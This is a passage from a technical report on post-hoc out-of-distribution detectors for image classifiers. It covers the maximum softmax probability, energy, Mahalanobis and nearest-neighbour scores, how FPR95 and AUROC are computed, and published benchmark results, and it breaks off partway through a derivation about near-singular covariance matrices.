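# Mahalanobis, Nearest-Neighbour and Energy Scores for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs Without Retraining

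## What a post-hoc detector is and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike those a machine-learning model was trained on, so that the surrounding system can withhold the model's prediction or refer the case to a person. Some researchers pursue essentially the same goal under the name "open-set recognition". Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier assigns every picture to one of its classes and cannot decline. A post-hoc detector is added to a trained classifier and flags unfamiliar inputs without changing the classifier's weights.

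### From a picture to a probability

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, birds, frogs and trucks. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) gave a CIFAR-10 classifier a picture of a digit from SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The digit belonged to none of the ten classes, but the classifier assigned one of them a probability of 0.99. The corresponding probability for a genuine CIFAR-10 photograph was 1.0.

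The way a classifier computes this number explains how it can go so wrong. An image passes through many layers, and the last hidden layer (the penultimate layer of the network) produces a vector of typically a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, the features. The final layer forms one weighted sum of the features for each class. These sums are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

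p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, softmax gives the first class a probability of about 94%. Logits of 1, −2 and −3 give the same result, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level. The exponential magnifies those differences, so a modest lead gives one class a probability close to 1. Because the probabilities of the known classes must sum to 1, softmax cannot assign any probability to "none of these classes".

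The simplest detector scores an input by its maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability the classifier assigns to its predicted class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average MSP was 91%, so the value alone is a poor measure of confidence. MSP was much more useful for ranking inputs, because familiar images tended to score even higher than noise. A randomly chosen digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. MSP also separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs in other domains, but not in all of them. For a model that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, a newspaper word outscored a weblog word only 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty,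 Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described MSP as a baseline that is not trivial to beat.

### A score and a threshold

MSP has the same form as all the detectors below. A function S assigns each input x a single number, the score, which the detector compares with a fixed threshold λ. If S(x) ≥ λ, the detector accepts the input and the classifier's answer stands; otherwise, it flags the input. The threshold is usually set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, which requires no unfamiliar ones.

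Each detector defines S differently. The energy score combines all the logits and keeps their overall level, which softmax discards. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from the input's features to the nearest cluster of training features, with one cluster per class. The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score measures the distance from the input's features to those of individual training examples.

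In this report, a higher score means that an input is more like the training data. Some papers use the opposite sign. For example, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines the score as a degree of strangeness and flags everything above the threshold. Changing the sign of the score converts between the two conventions, but anyone who combines code from two sources should first check which convention each uses.

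### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Zhang and colleagues formally define a distribution as OOD when nearly all its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has almost none. Benchmarks use a simpler test based on the label. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a picture of a truck is ID, and a picture of an apple or a mountain is OOD.

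These two definitions conflict when an image's appearance changes but its content does not. A badly blurred photograph of a dog may be very improbable under the training distribution, but it is still a dog. This is covariate shift, a change in how inputs look (blur, style, camera) that leaves the correct class unchanged. Zhang and colleagues count such images as ID because a person labelling dogs would not call a blurry one unknown. They note that another library, PyTorch-OOD, scores flagging them as correct. A detector that flags blurred dogs therefore scores worse under Zhang and colleagues' protocol than under PyTorch-OOD's.

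OpenOOD is a public benchmark suite and code library. It pairs each ID dataset with several OOD datasets, which are grouped into near-OOD sets, whose images closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD sets, whose images are plainly different. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection* (2025) still reported results on OpenOOD version 1.5.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
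|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For the two CIFAR datasets, the benchmark groups out-of-distribution data by content. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of everyday things, such as apples and bottles, and its photographs come from the same source as CIFAR-10's, so the two differ in little except subject. The far group consists of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers, surface patterns and scenery. The benchmark leaves out 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlap with CIFAR, because a detector would otherwise be penalised for correctly accepting them.

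Distance in meaning is hard to judge against ImageNet-1K's thousand varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. They put SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 further ImageNet categories) and NINCO (5,879 hand-picked images) in the near group because detectors did poorly on both. The gap between near and far results on ImageNet is therefore partly a product of the sorting, and is not independent evidence that resemblance causes the difficulty. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), grouped the ImageNet datasets differently, with iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near and house numbers, digits and textures as far, so "near-OOD" ImageNet figures from 2022 and 2023 refer to different images.

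### FPR95 and AUROC on ten scores

Published comparisons mostly use two metrics, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

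Suppose a detector gives five ID images and five OOD images these scores:

- ID: 9.1, 8.4, 7.7, 6.9, 4.2
- OOD: 8.0, 3.8, 3.1, 2.6, 1.5

To accept at least 95% of the five ID images, the threshold must accept all of them, since four would be only 80%. This puts the threshold at 4.2. One OOD image, which scores 8.0, is also accepted, so FPR95 is 1/5, or 20%. AUROC is the fraction of the 25 possible pairs of one ID and one OOD image in which the ID image scores higher. This is true of all but three pairs, because the OOD image at 8.0 scores higher than the ID images at 7.7, 6.9 and 4.2, so AUROC is 22/25, or 88%.

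If the lowest ID score drops from 4.2 to 3.0, the threshold drops with it, the detector accepts three OOD images, and FPR95 rises to 60%. AUROC falls only to 80%. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID inputs because they set the threshold, while AUROC averages over all thresholds.

The difference matters on real data. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN as the OOD set and measured an AUROC of 89.9%. On a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel propose but call debatable, this is "good" and just short of "excellent". However, at the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the same detector also accepted about two thirds of the SVHN images.

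The two metrics can also rank detectors differently. On the same pair of datasets, but with another network, Liu and colleagues found that replacing MSP with the energy score improved FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but worsened AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%. FPR95 deserves more weight if the detector will run at the 95% setting, while AUROC is the better guide if the operating point is still undecided.

Many papers report a third metric, AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. It depends on the proportion of ID and OOD images in the test set and on which group is the positive class, so it is hard to compare across papers.

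### Conventions that differ from paper to paper

FPR stands for false positive rate, and its meaning depends on which inputs are the positives. Under the definition above, ID inputs are positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector wrongly accepts. Liu and colleagues use this convention, and so does *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the kNN score.

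Lee and colleagues also treat ID as positive, but they report the share of OOD inputs rejected, in a column labelled "TNR at TPR 95%". This is 100% minus FPR95, so higher is better. Their 32.5% for MSP in the SVHN test above corresponds to an FPR95 of 67.5%.

Treating OOD inputs as the positives changes what FPR95 measures. It becomes the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. In the original ten-score example, catching all five OOD images requires a threshold above 8.0. Three of the five ID images then fall below it, so FPR95 is 60% instead of 20%. AUROC stays at 88% because reversing the roles doesn't change any pairwise comparison.

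Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, traced this mismatch through the literature and found that some papers never state which convention they follow. One simulated detector with an AUROC of about 85% had an error rate of 46% under one convention and 80% under the other.

Yang and colleagues treated ID inputs as the positive class in the first version of OpenOOD, but Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive in version 1.5. FPR@95 values from version 1.5 should not go in a table with values from the energy or kNN papers before someone checks what the code computes. The main results for version 1.5 are AUROC values, which this change does not affect. The supplement to *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) avoids the ambiguity with a notation that names both groups, FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95,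 where S-OOD means inputs from classes the model never learned.

A practical reason to treat ID as positive is that the threshold then depends only on ID data, which an operator has. With OOD as positive, the threshold changes with the OOD test set, so nobody can set it that way for inputs not yet seen. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue for a single threshold across all OOD sets for the same reason.

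### What "no auxiliary model or tuned hyperparameters" demands

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses rather than computes from the training data. A detector that works without an auxiliary model or tuned hyperparameters must leave the classifier's weights unchanged and use no second network. It also can't learn from outlier data, meaning a collection of OOD examples, and nobody may choose its settings by checking how well they separate OOD examples.

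Several well-known results fail this test even though the basic score behind them passes. Liu and colleagues, for example, present two methods in one paper. The plain energy score, which they call parameter-free, uses a trained classifier without changing it. Their fine-tuned version fails because it retrains the network with a large set of outlier images scraped from the web.

The plain Mahalanobis score requires only averages over the training features. Lee and colleagues' full version also adds a small perturbation to each input and combines scores from several layers, with weights from a logistic regression (a small extra model). They tuned it on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset used for the test. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, the plain score rejected 54.5% of OOD images and the full version 96.4%. When the full version was tuned on adversarial examples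 instead (ID images altered to mislead the classifier), it rejected 75.8%. A good part of the headline result thus depended on tuning with images from the test's OOD dataset.

The kNN score is closer to borderline. It needs no extra network and no outlier data to run, but someone has to choose k, the rank of the neighbour whose distance it uses. Sun and colleagues chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100 after trying ten values. OpenOOD v1.5 can search for such settings automatically on a validation set that includes OOD images from classes not used in the test. This is fairer than tuning on the test images, but a user without OOD examples cannot repeat it.

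| Detector | Reads from each input | Computes from training data | Leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Largest softmax probability | Nothing | Threshold |
| Energy | All logits | Nothing | Threshold; temperature, if not left at 1 |
| Mahalanobis (plain) | Features | One mean per class and one shared covariance matrix | Threshold |
| kNN | Features scaled to length 1 | A stored feature vector for each training example | Threshold; k |

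MSP and energy can therefore be used with a classifier downloaded without its training data, if the user has enough ID inputs to set the threshold. Mahalanobis and kNN need the training images or features already extracted from them, and Mahalanobis also needs the class labels.

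## The energy score: reading the logits

The energy score of Liu and colleagues is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which nobody can recover from the probabilities alone.

### From the softmax denominator to a score

The name comes from energy-based models, which give a low energy to combinations that fit together and a high energy to those that do not. Liu and colleagues define the energy of an image x paired with class k as minus the logit, E(x, k) = −z_k, so a class with a large logit has a low energy. To get one number for the whole image, they combine the K energies with a formula from statistical physics, the Helmholtz free energy:

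E(x) = −T · log( exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T) )

T is a temperature, which they leave at 1. The detector uses the negative of this energy, so that familiar inputs score higher:

S(x) = log( exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K) )

This operation is called log-sum-exp. The detector runs the classifier once, applies log-sum-exp to the pre-softmax logits and compares the result with the threshold. The classifier makes that forward pass anyway, so the detector adds only K exponentials and a logarithm. Later methods that first edit the network's activations still compute the score with the same formula.

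Code should subtract the largest logit before exponentiating and add it back after taking the log, as the built-in log-sum-exp functions in common libraries do. Otherwise, in half precision (float16), exp(z) overflows once z passes about 11.1, and a confident classifier can easily produce a logit that large. The energy score can't be computed from a classifier that returns only probabilities, because the log-sum-exp of log-probabilities is 0 for every input.

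### What MSP leaves out

MSP is the largest exponentiated logit divided by the denominator. Taking logarithms gives an identity that Liu and colleagues use to compare the two scores:

log MSP(x) = max z_k − S(x) = max z_k + E(x)

Both the largest logit and the energy score tend to be higher for ID inputs. MSP subtracts one from the other, which cancels the overall level they share. Three sets of logits show the effect:

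| Logits | MSP | Largest logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 5, −3, −4 | 0.9995 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0.3333 | 5 | 6.1 |

The first two rows differ by exactly 5 in every logit. MSP cannot tell them apart, while the energy score differs by 5.

The CIFAR-10 photograph and the SVHN digit described earlier have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, and energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. A detector needs only the ranking, and both scores rank the photograph above the digit. The larger gap in energy does not show that energy is more useful, because the two scales are not comparable. The experiment on whole datasets tests whether energy ranks inputs better in general.

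### MaxLogit, a close relative

Rearranging the identity gives S(x) = max z_k − log MSP(x). For the SVHN digit, −log 0.99 is about 0.01, so the largest logit contributes about 7.10 of the 7.11 score. A simpler score, MaxLogit, uses the largest logit alone. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) credits it to Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) and calls it a strong baseline for image recognition.

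*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) states that, at temperature 1, the energy score is always greater than the largest logit, by at most log K. The gap reaches log K when all the logits are equal. This maximum is about 2.3 for ten classes, 4.6 for a hundred and 6.9 for a thousand, so the two scores can differ more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

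When MSP and energy rank two inputs differently, energy ranks the one with the less clear winner as more in-distribution. In the table, the second and third rows have the same largest logit, so MaxLogit scores them equally. MSP ranks the second higher because one class clearly wins. Energy ranks the third, a three-way tie, higher because the runners-up add to its sum. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) identifies these opposite effects of the runners-up and compares the three scores on three networks. MSP had the lowest FPR95 on a ResNet-50d, energy on a MobileNetV3 and MaxLogit on a Swin Transformer, so the best way to treat the runners-up depends on the classifier.

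Energy and MaxLogit are also both more likely to flag a familiar image as OOD if its class tends to produce low logits, because the same threshold applies to every class. Guarrera and colleagues plotted the winning logits of the CIFAR networks that Liu and colleagues had used, and found that the typical size of these logits differs from class to class. *TriScore* (2026) addresses this by subtracting each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy.

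### Does the energy score measure density?

Liu and colleagues do not present energy as merely a convenient summary of the logits. They argue that it tracks the probability density of the inputs, p(x), which would make it a principled way to find images that are improbable under the training distribution. The argument starts from a general recipe for turning an energy function into a density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

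Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible images, and dividing by it makes the density integrate to 1. Taking logarithms gives log p(x) = S(x) − log Z. Nobody can compute Z for real images, but it is the same for every image, so S(x) and p(x) rank images in the same order. Liu and colleagues conclude that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs".

*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) repeats this claim almost word for word, and *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also drops Z because it is constant.

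The algebra is correct, but it does not show that the density defined from the logits resembles the distribution the training images came from. Even in a network with random weights, the energy score is just as perfectly aligned with the density defined from that network's logits. The claim needs a further argument about how training affects the density.

#### The argument from the training loss

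Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For an image with correct class y, the loss is

loss = S(x) − z_y

A training step on this loss raises the logit of the correct class and lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first class is correct. If the step could change the logits directly, a small one would change them in the proportions +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. The log-sum-exp depends most on the largest logits, so the rise in the first outweighs the falls in the others, and the energy score goes up. This happens whenever the correct class has more than half the probability. Repeated over the training set, such steps should raise the scores of familiar images, but they don't directly raise the scores of OOD images.

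This makes it plausible that ID inputs score higher on average, but the score is still far from a density estimate. The network applies the same weights to every image, so a training step that raises the score of a dog photograph may raise the score of a wolf or a carpet by just as much. The loss has no term that penalises high scores on images outside the training set.

#### The objection: a free constant

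A more basic problem is that cross-entropy does not determine the energy at all. Take any function c(x) of the input and add its value to every logit for that input. The loss becomes

(S(x) + c(x)) − (z_y + c(x)) = S(x) − z_y

The constant cancels, so the loss, predictions and probabilities don't change, but the energy score becomes S(x) + c(x). If c(x) = −2S(x), the new score is −S(x), which reverses the ranking of the images. Two classifiers can therefore give the same probabilities for every image while one has an energy AUROC of 91% and the other 9%.

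Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) pointed out this freedom in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, which introduced the density reading that Liu and colleagues draw on. Shifting the logits does not affect an ordinary classifier, so their level is free to represent p(x), and Grathwohl and colleagues added a second training objective to make it do so. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023), which studies the same kind of model, also notes the extra degree of freedom. Liu and colleagues kept the formula for p(x) but dropped the extra training, which makes their score post-hoc.

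Marín (2026) uses this observation in *ZeroPoint* to object to thresholding the energy. A threshold compares the score with a fixed level, but the loss sets no such level. Marín argues that if the detector works, it does so because of regularities that training happens to produce. Marín instead proposes a model that chooses among listed options for a text and has an extra answer, "none of these", whose energy is always zero. This requires retraining, so it cannot be applied to a finished classifier.

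#### What sets the level in practice

The loss permits any c(x), but gradient descent restricts which c(x) a network can learn. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, with one weight vector per class. In a gradient step, the changes to these vectors sum to zero across the classes, because the predicted probabilities and the target probabilities both sum to 1. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that training with softmax and cross-entropy therefore conserves the sum of the weight vectors. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) derives the same result for their mean, provided the arithmetic is exact.

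The sum starts out small in a typical random initialisation. Weight decay, a common training option that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, pulls it closer to zero. A network trained this way should produce logits that average close to zero for every input, although optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step separately, can move the average away from zero. This is a reasonable but partial answer to the objection, because the training procedure largely determines the constant even though the loss does not.

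The answer has a price for the density reading. If the logits average exactly zero, the energy score follows from the probabilities alone:

S(x) = −(log p₁ + … + log p_K) / K

In such a network, the first two rows of the earlier table could not both occur, because they differ only in their average. The energy score would then contain no information missing from the softmax probabilities. It would still rank inputs differently from MSP, because it also depends on how low a probability the classifier assigns to each of the other classes. For example, probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005 have the same MSP as 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, but the first set gives a score of about 3.5 and the second about 4.6.

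This fits a simpler account of why the score works, in which the classifier finds strong evidence for one class in a familiar image and weaker evidence in most unfamiliar ones. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that ID images tend to have a higher largest logit, while OOD images tend to have higher logits for the classes not predicted. When the average logit is fixed, a lower top logit means higher ones elsewhere, so both differences are part of the same pattern.

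*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that all logit-based scores, including energy, measure uncertainty about the label and not whether the input came from the training distribution. The energy score should therefore fail when the classifier is confident about an out-of-distribution input. For example, a classifier that has learned only to separate trucks from cars may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

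#### Would density be the right target?

Even a perfect density estimate might be a poor detector. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that ranking images by their true density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates ID images from uniform noise. We have little reason to expect such a classifier to flag a well-formed photograph of an unfamiliar animal.

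Experiments with models that do estimate density support this. Grathwohl and colleagues tested Glow, a generative model that computes densities exactly, with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD. Its AUROC was 5%, which means it gave the house numbers a higher density than the CIFAR-10 photographs in about 95% of pairs. Their own model, which had extra density training, reached 67%. Liu and colleagues compared that with the energy score of an ordinary classifier, which reached 91%. With CIFAR-100 as OOD, the density-trained model reached 67% and the classifier 87%. With CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the figures were 75% and 78%. The networks differed, so the gaps are not exact. Still, the classifier with no density training did better on all three sets, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that energy works because it estimates density. Elflein (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection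 with Energy-based Models*, likewise found that energy-based models trained as density estimators had no inherent advantage over other density estimators on most datasets.

The level of the energy has a clear meaning in one setting, when the model is fine-tuned to give ID images low energy and outliers high energy. This variant falls outside this family of detectors because it needs outlier data. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal result of this fine-tuning ranks inputs by the probability that they are ID rather than from the outlier collection.

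### The 2020 experiment

The case for the plain energy score thus rests on measurements. Liu and colleagues trained a WideResNet, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100. They computed both MSP and energy from the same trained network, so any difference comes from the score alone. The six OOD sets were Textures, SVHN, Places365, iSUN and two versions of LSUN, one cropped and one resized. Both iSUN and LSUN are collections of scenes. Each cell below gives the figure for MSP first and energy second, in per cent.

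| OOD set | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28 → 52.79 | 88.50 → 85.22 | 83.29 → 79.41 |
| SVHN | 48.49 → 35.59 | 91.89 → 90.96 | 84.59 → 85.82 |
| Places365 | 59.48 → 40.14 | 88.20 → 89.89 | 82.84 → 80.56 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 → 8.26 | 95.65 → 98.35 | 66.54 → 35.32 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15 → 27.58 | 91.37 → 94.24 | 82.42 → 79.47 |
| iSUN | 56.03 → 33.68 | 89.83 → 92.62 | 82.80 → 81.04 |
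| Average | 51.04 → 33.01 | 90.90 → 91.88 | 80.41 → 73.60 |

On CIFAR-10, energy lowered FPR95 on every set, by 18 points on average, which is a large gain for changing one line of code. The average AUROC rose by only one point, and on textures it fell by more than three, even though FPR95 improved there. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, energy accepts fewer textures than MSP, but at some stricter thresholds it must accept more. The FPR95 gain therefore may not carry over to a detector run at a strict setting.

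On CIFAR-100, energy lowered the average FPR95 by 6.8 points relative to MSP, but about three quarters of that drop came from the cropped LSUN images. Across the other five sets, the average fell only from 83.2% to 81.3%, and on SVHN energy did slightly worse than MSP. With either score, a detector set to keep 95% of CIFAR-100 images would accept about four out of five OOD images from those five sets. The average AUROC rose from 75.53% to 79.56%, a somewhat larger improvement than on CIFAR-10.

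Liu and colleagues also ran the Mahalanobis detector, which, unlike energy, had settings to tune. Its average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 37.08%, slightly higher than energy's. On CIFAR-100 its average was 54.04%, well below energy's, and it accepted 39% of the texture images, compared with 79% for energy. But it accepted 91% of the cropped LSUN images, while energy accepted 35%.

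## The Mahalanobis score: distance to class clusters

The energy score is computed only from the logits. In a CIFAR-10 classifier with 512 features, the final layer maps the features to ten logits, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any logit. If an unfamiliar image differs from the training data only in those directions, no score computed from the logits can detect the difference. The Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues instead measures distance in the feature space.

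### One Gaussian cloud per class

Lee and colleagues model the features of each class as a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a cloud of points that is densest at its centre and thins out faster in some directions than in others. The mean vector μ_c gives the centre of class c. The covariance matrix Σ gives the cloud's size, shape and orientation. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. Each class has its own mean, but all classes share one Σ, so the clouds are identical copies centred on different points. The density of a feature vector f of length d under class c is

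p(f | c) = exp(−½ D_c²(f)) / √((2π)^d det Σ)

where D_c² is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the class mean:

D_c²(f) = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The denominator of the density is the same for every class, so the class nearest to f by this distance is also the one under which f is most probable. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) notes that this equivalence depends on the shared covariance. If each class had its own covariance matrix, the determinants would differ, and a detector would have to compare full log-densities.

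### Why the model gives a softmax classifier

Suppose class c makes up a fraction π_c of the data. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of class c as π_c p(f | c), divided by the sum of the same product over all classes. Expanding the exponent shows what happens in that division:

−½ D_c²(f) = −½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term on the right does not depend on the class, so it cancels. The rest is linear in f:

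P(c | f) = exp(w_cᵀf + b_c) / (exp(w₁ᵀf + b₁) + … + exp(w_Kᵀf + b_K))

with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c. This has the form of an ordinary classifier's final layer, a weighted sum for each class followed by softmax. If the classes had different covariances, the quadratic term would not cancel and the result would not be a softmax over linear functions of the features.

### Why a softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features

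Lee and colleagues conclude from this derivation only that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might" follow such Gaussians. The caution is necessary, because many other distributions lead to the same classifier. Take any non-negative function h(f) and let

p(f | c) = h(f) · exp(w_cᵀf − a_c)

where a_c is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1 (assuming the integral is finite). Bayes' rule cancels h(f), and the result is again a softmax classifier. Gaussian clouds correspond to one particular choice, h(f) = exp(−½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f). For a non-Gaussian case, imagine a single feature spread evenly between −1 and 1, with two classes whose probabilities follow a softmax in that feature. The classifier is exact, but within each class the feature has a lopsided distribution that stops abruptly at −1 and 1.

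The cross-entropy loss depends on P(c | f) and not on h(f), so it doesn't require Gaussian features. It also doesn't require the energy score to track input density.

To support their model, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance. With a 34-layer ResNet, a convolutional network, this rule classified 94.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the softmax layer. It was less accurate than the softmax layer with a DenseNet, also convolutional, on CIFAR-100 (74.0% against 77.6%) and with an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet (63.3% against 68.7%). Good accuracy shows that the distances rank the classes sensibly for familiar images, but it is weak evidence about the shape of the clusters far from their centres, where a detector has to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

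A conference reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper asked whether the Gaussian assumption was reasonable and why every class should have the same covariance. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, called the shared covariance implausible. A softmax layer compares features by direction, so each class tends to stretch outwards from the origin in its own direction, and a single covariance cannot fit them all. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, confirmed that some strong ImageNet classifiers violate both assumptions.

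### Fitting the detector

The detector can still be useful if the model is only approximate. Fitting it takes one pass over the N training images and no gradient steps:

1. Run each training image through the finished network and record its features f_i and its label y_i.
2. For each class, average the features of its N_c images to get μ_c.
3. Subtract from each f_i the mean of its own class, and average the products to get the pooled covariance: Σ = (1/N) · sum over i of (f_i − μ_{y_i})(f_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ.
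4. Invert Σ and store the inverse with the class means.

For a new input, the detector computes the features, finds the squared distance to every class mean and takes the smallest. The score is its negative:

S(x) = −min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The class with the nearest mean may differ from the class the softmax layer predicts, and the score uses the nearest mean regardless.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. A standard covariance function applied to all the features at once subtracts the overall mean, which adds the spread between classes to the spread within them and results in a different detector.

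Besides its link to softmax, pooling the classes provides more data for estimating the covariance matrix, which has 131,328 distinct entries for 512 features. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a separate 512-feature covariance matrix for each class could not be inverted. The pooled estimate uses all 50,000 images.

With enough images per class, sharing one covariance matrix across classes can help or hurt. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) compared shared and separate covariances on a CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 features and 5,000 images per class. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the shared covariance rejected 53.8% of SVHN images and separate covariances rejected 41.3%. With CIFAR-100 as OOD, the shared covariance rejected 24.1% and separate covariances 37.6%. Euclidean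 distance to the nearest class mean did better than either, rejecting 55.0% of SVHN and 41.6% of CIFAR-100 images. But on a CIFAR-100 network tested against SVHN, Euclidean distance rejected only 12.2%, compared with 29.1% for the shared covariance. Maciejewski and colleagues concluded that no version was best in every case.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, with means (0, 0) and (4, 0). The shared covariance is diagonal, with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The standard deviations are therefore 2 and 0.5, and each cloud is four times as wide as it is tall. Inverting a diagonal matrix inverts each entry, so the squared distance from a point (u, v) to a mean (m, 0) is

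D² = (u − m)² / 4 + v² / 0.25

The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lie at an ordinary distance of 2 from the nearest mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are very different:

| Point | Ordinary distance to nearest mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Score | MSP under the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2² / 4 = 1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2² / 0.25 = 16 | −16 | 0.88 |

The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean, and (0, 2) is four. Under the model, about 61% of a class's members have a squared distance from their mean greater than 1, and only about one in 3,000 has a squared distance greater than 16. A detector with a threshold of, say, −9 would accept (2, 0) and flag (0, 2).

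MSP ranks the two points in the opposite order. The point (2, 0) is quite typical of the training data, but it is halfway between the classes, so the classifier gives them equal probability. The point (0, 2) is closer to the first class, which the classifier gives a probability of 0.88. The second feature doesn't affect the classification because the two class means have the same value for it. Moving the point from (0, 2) to (0, 100) therefore leaves the probability at 0.88 but raises the squared distance from 16 to 40,000.

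### The directions that classification ignores

Kamoi and Kobayashi found a similar pattern in a real network, a ResNet with 512 features trained on CIFAR-10. They sorted the directions in feature space by how much the training features varied along them. A classifier using only the top nine directions reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512, while one using only the other 503 reached 20.5%, about twice the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

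The low-variance directions mattered more for detecting SVHN. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 93.9% with all directions, 94.1% with only the 503 lowest-variance directions and 88.1% with only the nine highest-variance ones. Kamoi and Kobayashi also replaced the class clusters with a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, ignoring the labels, and AUROC was still 93.9%.

This weakens the original motivation for the score. Lee and colleagues derived it from the classifier's own probabilities, but on this pair of datasets most of the useful signal came from directions that hardly affect those probabilities. The score detects this signal because it uses the covariance to scale distances, so even a small displacement counts as a large distance in a direction where the variance is small.

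### When the covariance is close to singular

The same division can also magnify noise. If λ_j is the variance along the j-th principal direction of Σ (its j-th eigenvalue) and y_j is the input's displacement along it, the squared distance is

D² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d

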